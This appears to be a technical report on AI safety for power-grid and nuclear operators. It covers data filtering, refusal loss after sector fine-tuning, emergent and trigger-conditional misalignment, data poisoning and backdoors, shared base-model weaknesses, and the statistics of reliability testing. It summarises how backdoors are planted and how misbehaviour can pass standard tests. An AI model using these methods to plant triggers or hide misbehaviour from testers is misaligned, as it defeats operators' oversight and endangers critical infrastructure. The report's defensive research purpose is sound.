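A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the abstract was in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

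A safeguard called circuit breaking did better on this test. It trains the model to scramble its internal processing of text on the unwanted subject, so the model did poorly even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtering covered some of the weaknesses of each, but none of the models withstood an attack that used both retraining and information in the prompt.

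Retrieval can supply knowledge that was left out of training, because the search program puts passages into the prompt. A utility could buy a model trained without relay manuals, then undo the omission by adding its own manuals to the document store. The tasks the model can help with then depend mostly on what the store contains and who may search it.

O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in this for developers who keep their weights private. These developers could serve everyone the same filtered model but give only trusted users access to a library of sensitive documents. A plant could similarly let its protection engineers search the relay manuals and give visiting contractors a smaller collection. The restriction would be an ordinary file permission, which is easier to check and change than a model's weights. It would fail if a contractor obtained the manuals and pasted them into the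 prompt.

### Accidents, users and thieves

Filtering training data gives an operator the most protection against people who can prompt the model but not retrain it, such as an employee who asks a careless question or an intruder using a stolen account. If the model never learned a subject, clever wording won't bring out detailed knowledge of it, though an intruder can still supply documents about it.

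Accidents are a more mixed case. A filtered model may still answer questions about subjects it doesn't know. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still tried to answer health questions, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". In a plant, a technician who asked about a missing subject could get a fluent but wrong answer with no warning. Developers can reduce this risk by training the model to decline such questions. After the same refusal training, models with the stronger form of token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned this poorly and also refused many ordinary questions.

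Filtering also doesn't change the model's willingness to obey. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but fails for general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Their tests of another team's models, which were trained without toxic and harmful text, fit this view. Filtering gave little extra resistance to retraining and made some attacks through the prompt more successful. A grid assistant with no knowledge of weapons could still follow an intruder's instruction to open a circuit breaker, so it needs the same runtime checks as any other model.

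Filtering the training data makes stolen weights harder to misuse, but a serious attacker could probably overcome that. The attacker may have no reason to try, because someone who wants general help with a cyberattack or a weapon can download an open-weight model instead of stealing one from a power company.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biology, out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that matched GPT-5.4 on the Los Alamos nuclear questions. It also reports that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology datasets. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company then fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, and the model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level in biological and chemical risk or in cyber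 risk. This test doesn't show how much the filtering contributed, because the model may have been too weak to reach that level even with unfiltered data. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of its biology tests.

The only information a thief could get from the operator's model and nowhere else is the operator's own, such as plant layouts, relay settings and known faults. If the operator trained the model on this information, the weights may contain it, and making the model narrower does not remove it. A utility can reduce this risk by keeping confidential facts in the document store and out of the training data. Stolen weights would then contain none of these facts, but a thief who also took the store would have them all.

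### Knowledge that the job requires

Filtering works best when the dangerous subject has nothing to do with the model's job. A grid assistant has no use for virology, so its developers can leave it out and lose nothing. Filtering is harder when the dangerous knowledge is about the sector itself, because the model needs that knowledge to do its job.

A protection relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and tells a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault. If it fails to act, the fault can damage equipment. If it acts without a fault, it disconnects a healthy line, and other lines must carry its load. Engineers who set and test relays need to know what causes each kind of failure, and so would someone planning an attack. Both can learn this from the same manuals and incident reports, so filtering those documents out of the training data would make the assistant safer but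 also useless for relay work.

Even neighbouring subjects are hard to separate. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medicine in their largest model, its error on their scale rose by 4.09 on medical questions, 0.59 on biology questions and 0.16 on general questions. The error rose more on biology than on general questions because biology shares much of its content with medicine. The useful and dangerous parts of relay knowledge overlap far more than biology and medicine do.

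Reading a conversation doesn't always reveal its purpose either. Anthropic built a classifier to detect worrying conversations about nuclear topics and found that real conversations are often hard to classify. It flagged some harmless discussions of current events, which a second system identified as harmless only after reviewing several conversations together. Staff at a nuclear plant would presumably set off many more false alarms, since they work with reactors every day.

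Roland and colleagues partly get around the problem by adding a small module to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. During training, text on a subject always updates that subject's module but updates the rest of the network only part of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. The developer can then switch the module off for some users or delete it before handing over the weights. They tested the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in a model of 800 million weights. It kept and removed these skills about as well as training five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the compute.

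The modular model also handled missing labels better than ordinary filtering did. When half the training text had no label, its remaining knowledge of the removed subjects matched that of an unfiltered model given 60% of its normal training. With ordinary filtering the figure was 85%, so the filter had achieved little.

A utility could use such a model to give its security team the cybersecurity module and everyone else a version without it. This helps when different people need different subjects, but not when one engineer needs all of a subject, including the part an attacker would want. Roland and colleagues say clean separation may be impossible for any method when capabilities overlap this much. For relay knowledge, the operator has to rely on controlling who can use the model, who can copy it and what equipment it can reach.

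## What does a fine-tuned model inherit from its general base?

Few operators will train a language model from scratch, because a model rarely learns to write well from one sector's text alone. Most will adapt a general model, as Hwang and colleagues did when they tuned Gemma 4 31B on reactor exam questions. Fine-tuning for one job leaves most of the base's other skills in place, including those the operator doesn't need. The adapted model also keeps the base's weaknesses, which form its inherited attack surface. Fine-tuning can also change behavior the operator didn't mean to change, such as when the model refuses requests.

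### Refusals after sector training

The most detailed measurements from a technical sector come from telecoms. In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small general models on harmless questions about telecom standards and engineering. They then gave them 125 harmful requests about phone networks, selected by telecom experts, and had another model judge whether each answer was unsafe. The table shows the share of answers judged unsafe.

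| Model | Before fine-tuning | After an 80-question dataset | After a 600,000-question dataset | After the large dataset and a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.3% | 14.0% | 28.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5% | 16.0% | 22.0% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 7.0% | 18.0% | 26.0% | 6.5% |

Even the tiny dataset more than doubled the rate for every model. Djuhera and colleagues explain that refusal training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. A model learns to begin with "I cannot", but a few tokens later its predictions are close to those of a model with no refusal training. A small change to those opening words can therefore let a harmful answer through.

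The repair in the last column uses a second LoRA correction, trained on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour. A program finds the layers where the telecom training has pulled the weights away from the direction of the original refusal training, and blends the safe correction into those layers. The repair lowered accuracy on telecom questions by at most 0.3 percentage points. A simpler method, mixing 2,500 refusals into the large dataset, reduced the unsafe share to between 5.5% and 8.2%.

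Two published telecom models did much worse, giving unsafe answers to 44% and 50% of the requests. Their developers had continued pretraining on telecom text and then taught the models to follow instructions, using examples that contained no refusals. Light repairs brought both rates below 10%. The name of the base model can easily mislead a buyer, because developers such as Meta publish one version with refusal training and another without it.

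Results from other sectors are similar but less consistent. ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) found in *CyberLLMInstruct* that fine-tuning on cybersecurity data made every model they tested easier to attack. In medicine, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, used 1,100 high-risk questions on subjects such as poisoning and overdoses. The general model Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. One medical version gave unsafe answers to 61.2% and another to 4.8%, so safety depends heavily on how a developer carries out the sector training. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compared two sizes of the general model Qwen3 with their medical versions in Japanese conversations. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger.

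*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports the smallest changes, in models of 1 to 2.6 billion weights fine-tuned for health, law and finance. Among models that already had refusal training, compliance with harmful requests rose by 3.3 percentage points on average. Mixing in safety examples made matters worse, raising compliance by 9.6 points on average. This conflicts with the telecom result, perhaps because these safety examples came from a general collection of conversations, while Djuhera and colleagues paired harmful questions with refusals.

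Paramkusham also corrected a measurement error. The scoring program looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed refusals that one model wrote with curly apostrophes. This made the model appear several times more compliant than it was.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts incoherently, that automated judges are unreliable on such answers, and that the choice of test or judge can change the conclusion. The medical model with 61.2% unsafe answers is from the UltraMedical family. On the tests in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical training consistently improved UltraMedical's safety, though it gave no significant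 benefit across all the models compared. An operator can't predict from any of these studies how much safety a particular model will lose, and has to measure it after every round of training.

### When narrow training changes general conduct

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on coding exchanges in which the assistant wrote code with security holes that the user had not requested and the assistant did not mention. When they asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. A version tuned on secure code did not behave this way.

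Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour led to bad behaviour in general, and they called the effect emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the reported size of the effect depends on the questions. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

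Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, tuning each on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Misalignment appeared again in GPT-4o. Only two of the 12 open-weight models showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. It also tended to appear after the model had learned most of the coding task. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, it appeared only after step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93% of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model would have learned.

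OpenAI doesn't let customers stop GPT-4o's training partway to inspect it, so Schreiber and Goldstein made each training step much smaller. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice had a stronger effect than fine-tuning on insecure code. It made all 12 models score worse on the alignment test, and early stopping never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of task performance. Part of the reason is that the test includes questions about harm and human safety, which overlap with bad medical advice, so the answers to them are hard to call unrelated to the training.

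Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, deal with this problem by leaving out test questions from the same field as the training data. They tuned eight open-weight models on 13 harmful or faulty datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. If a model misbehaves at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score is

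(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 20% to 60% covers half the remaining distance to 100%, so it scores 0.5. The average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. This shows that smaller models can be badly affected by other kinds of data, though Schreiber and Goldstein's finding about very large models may still hold, since none of these eight has more than 70 billion weights. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a separate test in which tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

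Gemma 4 31B, the base of the reactor exam model, had the second-lowest average score, 0.079. But it scored 0.425 for deception, so a model with a low average can still change a lot in one kind of conduct. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect the method more than the model, because the LoRA correction did not reach part of that model's unusual design. Ministral, at the high end of the scores, lost nearly seven percentage points on ordinary ability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be poorer answers.

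The study's most useful result for operators is that scores stayed near zero when Domingues and colleagues tuned the models on the same prompts with proper answers, which they did for 12 of the 13 datasets. Correct relay manuals and sound maintenance advice should therefore carry little risk of this effect. A utility would have more reason to worry about old control code with hard-coded passwords, or work records in which staff skipped safety steps and nobody objected.

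*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. Much of that improvement came from a difference in answer length, and after the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### Fixes that may only hide the problem

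A model's susceptibility to emergent misalignment seems to come partly from its base. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal signals before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how it would answer afterward. Changing what the base learns in pretraining has not solved the problem so far. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study that tried four mixes of pretraining data and found emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning with all four.

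Developers can also intervene during fine-tuning. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compared five methods. The best overall was to mix general examples into the training data, choosing those where a well-behaved model and a misaligned one differ in how well they predict the text. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) instead identifies a small set of internal features that control the misaligned behaviour and penalises the model for strengthening them. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six fields without harming task performance, but the misalignment returned after long enough training.

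A clean test result after such a fix is weaker evidence than it looks. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good conversations. Under the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. Training on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code did not fully remove the problem either.

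In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The tuned model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A plant's assistant could fail in the same way. If the bad examples in its training data came from work orders, the assistant might pass a general safety test and misbehave only on prompts laid out like a work order. Testers can check for this by putting safety questions into the plant's forms and templates. A grid surrogate doesn't need this kind of test because it has no behavior beyond its task for the bad examples to change.

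### Planted documents

An attacker can also change a model's behaviour by planting documents in its training data, which is called data poisoning. When the planted behaviour appears only in response to a particular phrase or pattern, it is a backdoor, and ordinary tests will probably miss it because they don't contain the trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports that poisoning a large model takes about as many documents as poisoning a small one. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The team, which included the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500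 documents to the training data, meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. Dividing that total by the size of each training set gives their share of the data.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share planted |
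|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

In the largest training set, about one token in 620,000 came from the attacker. If the attack had needed the same share of tokens as in the 12-billion-token set, it would have taken about 5,400 documents instead of 250.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but planted some examples in which it complied after a trigger phrase. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of planted examples. An adapted model is therefore exposed to poisoning through both the web text used to train its base model and the sector data the operator adds.

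Making a model produce gibberish is a crude form of sabotage, and more complicated behaviour may take more documents to plant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened one of them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) offers some evidence about later training, but for planted opinions rather than backdoors. It simulated an attacker who posts in public discussions to make a model favour one thing over another. After training to follow instructions, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%.

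A curated sector corpus reduces exposure to poisoned data because strangers can't write to it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes web text, which anyone can add to, from later training stages, which ordinary web users can't reach. A model trained only on a plant's own archive avoids the open web. But the protection depends on who can add to the archive, and that includes equipment vendors, who supply manuals, and contractors, who write many of the reports.

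The archive's small size does not by itself protect against poisoning. If about 250 documents can affect a model trained on 260 billion tokens, there is no reason to expect an attacker to need more when there is less clean data. Souly and colleagues didn't pretrain models on anything as small as one plant's archive, so the exact number for an archive that size is unknown.

People can defend a small archive by reading all of it, which isn't feasible for a large one. At five minutes a document, one person could read 10,000 documents in about 830 hours. A training set of 260 billion tokens would hold about 155 million documents of the length used in the experiment. Reviewers would easily spot gibberish, but they might miss a plausible manual with one wrong instruction. A small archive therefore helps only if someone checks the documents and records where each came from.

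### Many operators on one base

A fine-tuned model can inherit flaws from its base even when the operator's own data is clean. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) that clean fine-tuning reduced hidden behaviour planted in a base model from 100% to between 7% and 20%. Tan, Wen and colleagues found in *One Leak Away* (2025) that attacks found on a public base model carry over best to the models fine-tuned from it. Keeping the adapted weights secret is still worthwhile, but it can't hide weaknesses that anyone can study in the published base.

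Tan and colleagues call a common base a shared attack surface, since one newly discovered vulnerability can threaten every system built on it. Suppose ten utilities each run a model that has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the models fail independently, there is about a 10% chance that at least one fails and practically no chance that all ten do. If every failure would come from the same flaw in a common base, the chance of any failure drops to 1%, but a failure would affect all ten utilities at once.

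Both cases average one failure every ten years across the group. The second is much worse for a power grid, because neighbouring utilities can help each other through a single failure but not when all of them fail at once. The same reasoning applies to two systems inside one plant. If a language model drafts a switching plan and another model with the same base reviews it, the reviewer may have the same blind spot.

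Customers of different products may not notice that their models share a base. Zhan and colleagues mention that Cursor, an American coding company, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cosine's Lumen Outpost, a British product sold as sovereign, starts from Kimi K2.6, a base from the same family. Two companies that both built on Meta's Llama would also share weaknesses, so this problem is separate from American politicians' objection that such bases are Chinese.

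A single national model has this fault too. If Britain's banks, telecoms companies and defence firms all ran Lumen Sovereign, control over the weights would let British engineers work on a flaw without waiting for a foreign supplier, but the flaw would still reach every customer on the same day. An attacker would also have more to gain from finding it.

Operators can reduce the danger by using different bases for systems that are meant to back each other up. The systems will still be only partly independent, because developers often train on the same public web pages, and one set of planted documents could reach several bases. A conventional program or a manual procedure shares less with a language model than another language model does.

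Domain models can also depend on a common source. If ten utilities buy the same pump classifier, or ten developers train surrogates with the same simulator, their models can all make the same mistake. Training from scratch removes the common base model, but an operator still has to check what else the systems share.

### What the base's developer contributes

A widely used base also brings safety work that a small domain team would struggle to do itself. Large developers pay people to attack their models before release (red-teaming) and train the models to resist the attacks they find. In the medical tests by Li and colleagues, four closed or remotely hosted general models gave unsafe answers to between 0.2% and 8.7% of the questions, while the seven medical models ranged from 4.8% to 62.7%. The hosted models are probably much larger and have different bases, which could explain some of the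 gap, but the results suggest that sector knowledge is a poor substitute for safety work.

A small team that trains a model from scratch inherits none of this safety work. Anwar and colleagues' textbook model has had no refusal training, but it is too weak for that to matter much. A domain model that could write useful operating advice would need its own refusal training and red-teaming. The telecom repairs suggest that refusal training need not take much data, since a thousand examples made a large difference. Red-teaming to find unanticipated attacks takes more people and time.

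Many more people look for flaws in a public base model than in one utility's private model. Some of them report the flaws they find, while others exploit them. A private domain model gives outsiders less to study, but its owner may be the only one looking for its flaws.

The developer of a hosted model can correct a flaw for every customer at once, but can also change the model without the operator's consent. An operator who runs open weights decides when to update. But a LoRA correction fits the particular weights it was trained on, so moving to a repaired base usually means repeating the fine-tuning and checking the results again. A utility that finds this too much work may stay on the old base for years, even after its flaws are publicly known.

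These benefits matter most for language models that take free text. A grid surrogate has no harmful requests to refuse, and a red team that specialises in chatbots would be little help in testing it. Its developers need power engineers who can find the new power line or heavy load that makes its predictions wrong.

### Attack routes that a domain model keeps

Training from scratch closes the route through the base model. Four others remain, and they are open for adapted models as well.

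Incorrect sensor data can mislead a model both in training and in use. Suppose a faulty vibration sensor reads low for a year, and a pump classifier's training data label those readings "healthy" while the pump is wearing out. The classifier will learn to label worn pumps healthy. An attacker who can alter the live readings can also cause errors without changing the model. If the false values stay within the normal range, a check on the operating envelope won't catch them, so the plant needs a second measurement that the attacker can't change from the same place.

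Many domain models learn from a simulator, and they copy its errors along with its physics. For example, one of Kemabonta and colleagues' solvers reported success even though nearly all its solutions overloaded a line. A developer who used those solutions as training examples would train a surrogate to treat overloaded lines as correct. A formal proof may not catch the error, because engineers often take the line ratings in the proof from the same files. An attacker could change just one of those ratings.

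Narrow and general models also run on much the same software. Libraries load the weights, do the multiplication and read the input files. An error or a malicious update in any of these libraries can change the output, regardless of what the model has learned. The memory error that Claude found in libexpat shows that even heavily used code can contain such flaws. An air-gapped plant still has to bring in software from outside, usually on a disk or through a supplier's engineer.

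Insiders may be the hardest attackers to keep out, because a domain model depends on engineers to choose the training data, label the faults, set the limits in the simulator and copy the finished weights to the plant. In a team of five, one person may do several of these jobs with nobody checking the work. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could be among the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied this less than poisoning through the web. Requiring a second person to approve each change to the training data would help, as would keeping the original sensor records on a machine that the model's developers can't write to.

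## How much testing does each kind of model need?

Engineers can rarely prove that a language model is correct, and nobody can predict how much safety a base model will lose in fine-tuning, so much of the evidence about a model has to come from testing. The number of tests an operator needs depends mainly on how rare failures have to be.

### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and testers draw n of those inputs independently. The chance that the model passes every test is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. For 95% confidence, testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

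e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in 10,000 demands, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 46,000 for 99% confidence. If the model fails once during testing, they need about 47,000 trials in total to support the 95% claim.

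Safety engineers use similar numbers. IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. It limits failures per demand for functions that act occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and failures per hour for functions that act often or continuously. The table applies the 3/n rule to the limits given in a poster by the instrument maker PR electronics.

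| Level | Failures per demand | Clean trials needed | Failures per hour | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | under 1 in 10 | 30 | under 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | under 1 in 100 | 300 | under 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | under 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | under 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

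Testers can split the running time among many copies, so 34 machines could complete the hours needed for SIL 1 in a year. It is also feasible to run enough trials to test per-demand targets for conventional software. Testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the computer-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands. Finland requires reactor shutdown to fail less than once in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence", according to its nuclear regulator, STUK. Showing this would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

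### Where testing runs out

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that some systems need. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If the system only just met that target, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000.

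Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record tells someone who starts with no other evidence. If a system has run for T hours without failing, they calculate that the chance of it running for another t hours is

T / (T + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure, it must first run for a billion hours without failure, unless there is strong evidence from other sources.

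A supplier's good record adds some evidence, but less than buyers might expect. If a development method has met its target n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A vendor whose first ten pump classifiers all met their targets would still have a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target with the eleventh. This estimate assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, and they point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

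Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which matters for domain models. The expected test time is

(inputs per mission × time per test) / allowed chance of failure.

A system may be testable if it receives few inputs and testers can run it quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the target is still one in a billion, testing takes 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 31.7 years at one an hour, and 16 days at one a month. Butler and Finelli expected little from this, since systems that receive few inputs usually need more computing for each one, and testers also have to work out the right answer each time. But a grid surrogate that a utility consults once an hour meets both conditions fairly well. If each test took a tenth of a second, 1,000 processors could finish the 31.7 years of testing in under 12 days.

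Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that testers can now simulate far more cases than in 1993, but say that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the program that judges the answers. If a reactor simulator gives the wrong physics in one condition out of 1,000, a billion runs inside it can't support a claim of one failure in a million about the real reactor. They also reject the fixed limits that others have attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because what testing can establish depends on the system, which may be anything from a protection system with a few lines of code to the vast network of programs used in air traffic control.

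Standards bodies and regulators therefore ask for more than test results. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. A document from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, says it is widely accepted that a safety assessment must also cover how developers specified, designed and coded the software. However, Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers still did not agree on what following the recommended practices for a SIL proves about the finished system.

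Many AI models still fail so often that a few trials are enough to rule out using them unchecked. The fine-tuned GridSFM surrogate, for example, overloaded a line in 24.1% of cases on an artificial Texas grid. Thirty trials would almost certainly have exposed this problem, so an operator would not need 30,000 to reject unchecked use.

### The reactor controller's 2,000 runs

The small language model that Lee and colleagues trained to move control rods is a better candidate. None of its 2,000 simulated runs ended more than 10% away from the target power. By the 3/n rule, this means with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.15% of commands, or about one in 670, lead to an error that large. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take another 28,000 runs without such an error.

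Smaller errors were common enough to measure directly. The model missed by more than 5% in 53 runs (2.65%), and the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3.3%. At the observed rate, a plant that issued one command a day would have about ten such misses a year.

Both figures depend on the mix of commands in the test. The model got within 5% on every medium and large change of power, but on only 86% of changes smaller than 10%. All 53 misses were therefore on small changes, and since they make up 14% of those changes, only about 380 of the 2,000 runs must have been small changes. If four-fifths of a real plant's commands were small changes, the same model would miss on about 11% of all commands. The evidence about large errors is also weaker for small changes, because 380 runs without a large error only show that the rate of such errors is below 0.8%.

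Every run also began with the rods in the same two positions. Lee and colleagues trained another version on two sets of starting positions and ran it 2,000 times from each. From the usual positions, 99.6% of runs ended within 5% of the target. From the mirrored positions, 90.3% did, 1.8% missed by more than 10%, and the worst run missed by 21.2%. This version is a different model, so its errors don't contradict the 0.15% bound on the original, but they show how much can depend on a condition that the original test held fixed. In a further version, the monitoring period ranged from 60 to 100 seconds instead of being fixed, and 83.4% of runs ended within 5% of the target.

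### Testing on realistic inputs

The expected distribution of a system's real inputs is its operational profile. If a share w₁ of the inputs are of one type, with failure rate p₁, and a share w₂ are of another, with failure rate p₂, and so on, the overall failure rate is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Testers can draw cases in the same proportions and apply the 3/n rule to the whole sample, or test each type separately and combine the results. For both methods, they need to know what share of cases each type makes up.

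An operator often knows what inputs a domain model will face, because the plant has been recording them for years. A year of half-hourly grid snapshots, like those Hydro-Québec used for GENCO, contains about 17,500 cases. If a surrogate model passed them all and the cases were independent, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about one in 5,800. But consecutive snapshots are nearly alike, so the evidence is weaker than that.

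Rare events need to be tested separately. Suppose storms account for one input in 1,000. A set of 30,000 realistic cases contains about 30 storms, and if the model handles all of them correctly, that only shows that it fails in fewer than one storm in ten. An operator who cares about storms has to simulate a few thousand of them. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* gives similar advice for shutdown systems, which rarely have to act. It recommends that testers concentrate on the readings that ought to trigger a shutdown, and include a period of normal running beforehand in case the software's memory affects the result. It also suggests running many copies of the software in parallel and checking their answers against a separately written program. For a grid surrogate, that program can be a conventional solver.

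Nuclear engineers already use this kind of statistical testing. Researchers working for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, developed a way to estimate how often a digital system fails on demand, and applied it to the control system of an experimental loop at a test reactor in Idaho. They intended the results to be used in a plant's overall risk assessment, which requires a failure probability for each component.

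A model with an open text box mostly lacks a usable profile. Staff change how they phrase questions as they learn what the model can do, and each answer may depend on the earlier conversation and on the documents the search program found. An operator can log several months of questions and estimate an error rate for those. But Littlewood and Strigini noted that even ordinary software varies greatly in reliability from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. The idea of a profile does not apply to an attacker at all. If one prompt in ten million makes the model ignore its instructions, random testing will almost never find it, but an attacker who does find it can use it every time.

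Judging the answers can also take a long time. A program can check voltages in a fraction of a second. But if an engineer needs five minutes to mark an answer about maintenance, 30,000 answers take 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

### Exams for the power sector

Question sets are the usual substitute. EPRI's set for electric power has more than 2,100 questions, according to Electrical India's *EPRI Publishes First Electric Sector Benchmarking Results of Public LLMs*. In 2025, EPRI tested four leading models on it three times each and reported the median score. Questions for experienced engineers got double weight, and those for experts got triple.

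| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Short answers with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |

The models scored about 27 points lower on average when they had to write the answer instead of choosing it from a list. Lucky guesses explain only a little of this gap. If each question had four options, a model that knew 83% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 87%. Seeing the options probably also helps by letting a model recognise an answer it could not produce or rule out implausible ones. Engineers in a control room or an office don't supply a list of options, so the lower scores are a better guide to how the models would perform there.

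EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today’s Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that the best open-weight models scored about 81% on multiple-choice questions, close to the leading closed models of a year earlier. It also warns that web search can introduce misleading material. All these models now have successors, which would probably score higher, and EPRI updates its online results as it evaluates new models.

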